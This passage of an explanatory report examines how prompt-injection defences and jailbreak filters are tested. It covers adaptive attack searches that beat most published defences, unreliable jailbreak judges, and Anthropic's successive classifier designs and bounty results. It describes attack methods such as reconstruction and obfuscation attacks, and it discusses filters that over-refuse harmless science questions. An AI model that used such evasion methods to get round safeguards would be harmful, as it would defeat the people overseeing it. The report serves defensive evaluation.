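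In the developers' own tests, attacks transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, a bigger drop than their white-box attack achieved. An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be searching poorly. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a poor search, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, or a success rate that doesn't rise with the perturbation budget.

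The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed none of these signs, and the new attacks did not disprove its claims. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They accepted that some of the techniques may be useful, but said that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive test.

### The twelve defences

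In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the same standard to language models. They chose twelve well-known defences of four types:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording that a program has optimised.
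- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks in the text going into or out of the model.
- Two use a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injected commands. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

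The attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results, and used the best texts to write the next set. In most tests, a language model wrote the candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In others, the researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

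Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The table gives the AgentDojo results for the other eight defences. All use Gemini 2.5 Pro except Meta-SecAlign, which is a separate model.

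| Defence | Success of the ready-made attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

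PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini are more favourable to these defences, since Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. But they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.

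### People against the search

More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two people. The search was about as good as a strong individual, but it could not replace a large group with varied ideas. GPT-Red's results suggest that automated attackers have improved since then.

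### What a credible test reports

A claim about a defence should be specific enough for others to disprove. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy with ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. For web agents, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a threat model in which the attacker can change a pop-up and the look of their own web pages, but not the user's task or the agent's prompt. The attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds.

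The attacker should design the attack after the defence is final. If the developers then change the defence to stop that attack, they need a new adaptive attack to test the new version.

When testers use several attacks, they should count a test case as broken if any of them works. Suppose three attacks each succeed on a different third of the cases. Reported separately, each attack would have a success rate of only 33%, but an attacker who tries all three would always succeed.

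The test results should also include false refusals and ordinary tasks the system no longer completes. PIGuard, for example, would look like a clear improvement if the table left out its last column.

Testers should report the success rate at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it levelled off. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. People then broke every scenario that the search had failed to break and that was also in the contest. A plateau shows only that one method has stopped finding new attacks, so a good test also needs a different kind of attacker.

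Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still satisfy every item on their checklist for evaluating defences.

### When the judge is wrong

When few attacks truly succeed, most of the successes a judge flags can be false, even if its error rate is low. Suppose 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 succeed and the judge flags 190 of them, along with 294 of the 9,800 failures. The measured success rate is then 4.8% (484 of 10,000), and about 61% of the flagged successes are false.

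In general, if p is the true success rate, s is the share of successes the judge catches and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{reported rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With this judge, a defence that stopped every attack would still have a reported success rate of 3%.

Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts at each request and counts the request as broken if the judge flags at least one reply. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful reply will appear to fail on 95% of requests.

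Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this effect with best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's false alarms.

People labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. According to the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the paper prints the percentages the other way round. Four other judges did little better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. These cases were unusually hard because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had already marked as safe, so the judges should be more accurate over a whole test.

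Judges can also miss real failures. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, all small chat models, caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful replies. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful replies that these models had correctly flagged, they changed their verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. Larger models with better instructions might do better.

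Both papers recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This works only if the precision comes from the same test, because precision depends on how common real successes are. The judge in the example above has a precision of 39% when 2% of attacks succeed, but 97% when half do. Testers therefore need people to check a sample of the flagged replies from each test. Tests of agents can often avoid this problem, because a program can check whether the agent made the forbidden tool call.

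### Defences tested in 2026

Adaptive tests became more common in 2026, but some used much stronger attacks than others. *MINE* (2026) tested its defence, which removes injected passages from documents, against an attacker with full knowledge of the method. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. The paper used a single hand-designed attack, so a persistent search might succeed more often.

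*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven earlier defences. On a small open model, the average success rate of the best attack rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt.

Checks outside the model look more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine defences against an adaptive attacker that tries to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it, and no secret got through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are a favourable case, though, because the developer knows exactly what to check for. Code that recognises bad medical advice would be much harder to write.

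Other systems restrict what an agent can do, whatever text it reads. Some make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the researchers' attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios, but they note that such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for systems that control an agent's actions, and says nobody yet knows whether such systems can withstand a strong adaptive attack.

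The models themselves have improved against known attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from the Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They therefore built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents search at the same time and share notes on what works.

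The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising dangerous requests. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record health measurements. The swarm succeeded even against the most robust models tested, and every model became less resistant when the attacker used a more capable model. The success rates don't measure the risk of serious harm, since a model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful result.

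### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can answer that a safeguard is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if a determined attacker can still beat it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes this argument, borrowing from computer security the idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to break a system. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the effort per success by dividing the attacker's average effort by the success rate. If each attempt costs $0.10 and 10% succeed, a success costs $1. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.5% raises the cost to $20, which would deter an attacker who expects to gain $5 but not one who expects to gain $1,000.

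Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence isn't truly secure if a day of computing on a cluster of chips can break it. This is the right standard for a claim of security, but a company deciding whether to install a filter also needs to know how many attackers it will deter.

How much MELON helps depends on who is attacking. In one contest task, it reduced people's success rate per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, which raises the average number of attempts per success from 9 to 250. It slowed the automated search much less. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 20 queries with MELON and 13 without.

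The cost of finding a jailbreak also varies widely between models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as combinations that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they didn't test methods that adapt to the target, so these two models may be less secure than the results suggest.

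Making attacks harder is a good defence when each success takes new effort and is worth little to the attacker. It works badly against universal jailbreaks, because one person can do the work of finding one and then share it with everyone. Timm and colleagues point out that it also does little good if the attacker can get the same help from a weaker model.

The defender also benefits from seeing failed attempts. A company that runs its own model can suspend an account after several suspicious requests, so an attacker who keeps failing may lose access, even if each query costs little. The company can't do this to someone who has downloaded the model and runs it privately.

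## A filter revised after each round of attack

Anthropic has published test results for several versions of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, so readers can trace how attacks changed it. The classifiers are separate models that check the messages going into and out of Claude and block those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system.

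The filter's main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps and usually can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on only one question is therefore much less useful to them.

### From written rules to classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry and the properties of household products. The developers turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

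1. A model without safety training writes requests on each topic, both forbidden and allowed, and answers them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Language models and programs multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, along with a fixed set of harmless text.

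The developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks. The allowed topics were as necessary as the forbidden ones. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples based on allowed topics, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at an acceptable rate of false refusals.

The input classifier checks the user's message before Claude answers. It also blocks attempts to set up a code that would disguise the answer. After every token of the reply, the output classifier gives a new score estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the reply partway through. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the part a user would already have seen was harmful in 1.17% of cases.

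### A prototype that refused too much

Sharma and colleagues made the first prototype very strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of the 405 people they invited, about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Each had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine of them answered more than six.

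The testers had more success against the judge than against the classifiers. In many of the highest-scoring reports, they had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had elicited very long answers that happened to include the terms the judge checked for. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had caused the result by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the reply.

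Willison criticised the goal because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why they think partial success matters less. In their example, a process has 50 steps, and a person has a 95% chance of completing each step with a full answer and a 50% chance with an answer half as detailed. With full answers from an unrestricted model, they have about an 8% chance of completing the whole process. The best tester got full answers to six of the ten questions. For an attacker who gets full answers at that rate and half-detailed ones for the remaining steps, the average chance per step is 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 0.0002%.

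The model assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody retries a failed one, which Sharma and colleagues admit is unrealistic. It also supports Willison's objection when the attacker already knows most of the process, because someone who needs help with only five steps still has a 27% chance of success with the same safeguard, down from 77% without it.

### A version people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a much longer list of allowed topics. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage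 points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of about 19 refusals, which is too few to rule out chance.

The extra refusals mostly affected people with questions about chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of a set of 1,000 real chemistry queries, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. The range of forbidden topics also affects the refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

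These results came from two different systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the more practical version had been tested only on a fixed set of prompts, with no one adapting their attacks to it.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Attackers tried to get the model to answer eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

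Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer. The successful methods included codes, role-play and replacing chemical names with harmless words. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The classifiers had a perfect record for only the first five days of the week-long challenge, and real attackers have more than a week. However, Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over a real attacker. A grading program told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have patched them.

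### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and tells Claude to reassemble it. The input classifier finds nothing suspicious in the separate pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier checks only the answer, which appears to be about cooking.

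Disguises of this kind also make Claude less accurate. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this, because the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Both attacks worked because neither classifier compared the reply with the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then keeps checking the reply in the context of that message. The existing input classifier could do this without special training, but it was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguard needed 50% more compute.

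To reduce computation, a smaller classifier checked all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the more accurate one. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because a flag led only to a second check, not a refusal.

### Reading the model's own activity

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. Ye and colleagues used the same kind of tool to study roles, but here it gives each token a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe uses activity from all of Claude's layers, which Claude has to compute anyway to write a reply, so it adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

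One alarming word shouldn't stop a harmless reply, so during training the score is averaged over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score 0, the average is only 0.5. Once the filter is in use, a running average serves the same purpose and needs less memory.

Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with an ordinary sentence, and a probe trained to score every token in it as harmful would learn to flag ordinary sentences. Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores highest. The probe is penalized almost nothing for giving the ordinary opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

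On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone. When the probe's score is high enough, the software sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the scores:

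$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the software blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. An exchange that scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets a final score of −0.25, so it goes through.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find internal activity harder to manipulate than the model's output. This is plausible for a closed model, but attackers who have a model's weights have already built suffixes that suppress its refusal direction, so a probe could in principle be fooled too.

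### What the second round of tests found

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gave.

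| Design | Cost relative to the original design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

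The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87% from the original 0.38%, but that figure was an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than it looks, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the original and final designs were equally vulnerable per query, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final one about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, their rewards and the version of Claude attacked. Still, testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, while four of the 13 vulnerabilities found in the original design let them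 get answers to all eight questions.

A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers could find. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts found one with considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger automated attack on closed models, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

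### Five harmless requests for each harmful one

When harmful requests are rare, a filter with a refusal rate of 0.05% can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. Even if it catches every harmful request, it will block about five harmless requests for each harmful one.

In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, f the false-refusal rate and s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught is

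$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{s\,p}$$

If only one request in a million is harmful, the filter blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. With a false-refusal rate of 0.38% and one harmful request in 10,000, the number is 38. (The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is a share of all queries, so it includes any harmful ones that the system caught, and the true false-refusal rate is somewhat lower.)

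Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each caught request would have done. Blocking five students to stop one person from making a nerve agent is easy to justify, but the same ratio would be hard to justify for a filter against rude jokes.

It also means that one flag is poor evidence against a user, though repeated flags are much better evidence. If false refusals were independent, about 5% of harmless users would get at least one in 100 requests, but only about 0.1% would get two or more. In practice they are not independent, because a chemist will keep asking about chemistry. Someone therefore has to look at what the user asked.

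### Other layers

Developers therefore combine filters with other safeguards. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training for the model and monitoring of conversations after they take place. Participants in the public challenge averaged almost 900 chats each, so monitoring has a good chance of catching someone who is still developing a jailbreak. It is less likely to catch someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person.

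Rapid patching addresses that problem if the company hears about the jailbreak. Anthropic runs a permanent bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, which also tests whether its monitoring detects the attacks. It also let the British and American government institutes examine several versions of the classifiers before using them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

OpenAI also uses filters in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues cite its documents for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a quick classifier that picks out conversations on sensitive topics, such as biology, and passes them to a check that uses more compute.

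### Fable 5

Anthropic used these layers on a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It set the filters to block more borderline requests than on earlier models. At launch they blocked almost all questions about biology, and Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. A blocked user often still gets an answer, because the software can pass the request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic uses the same arrangement for Fable 5.1. The company can use a stricter filter because this fallback makes a false refusal less of a problem for the user.

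Before the launch, government institutes, private companies and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, though it doubts that any developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. Citing the model's documentation, CNAS reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This jailbreak presumably did not unlock a wide enough range of abilities to count as universal.

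Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon and other companies reported that they had bypassed the model's safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access. The company called the problem a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while officials stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner.

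People had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK says the level depends partly on how much ability the attacker gains and how broad that gain is. CNAS suggests that the government should also consider how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July. Tom's Hardware describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block the technique Amazon's researchers had flagged, and says CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its order. A filter aimed at one technique gives little assurance about variations on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine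 coding and debugging.
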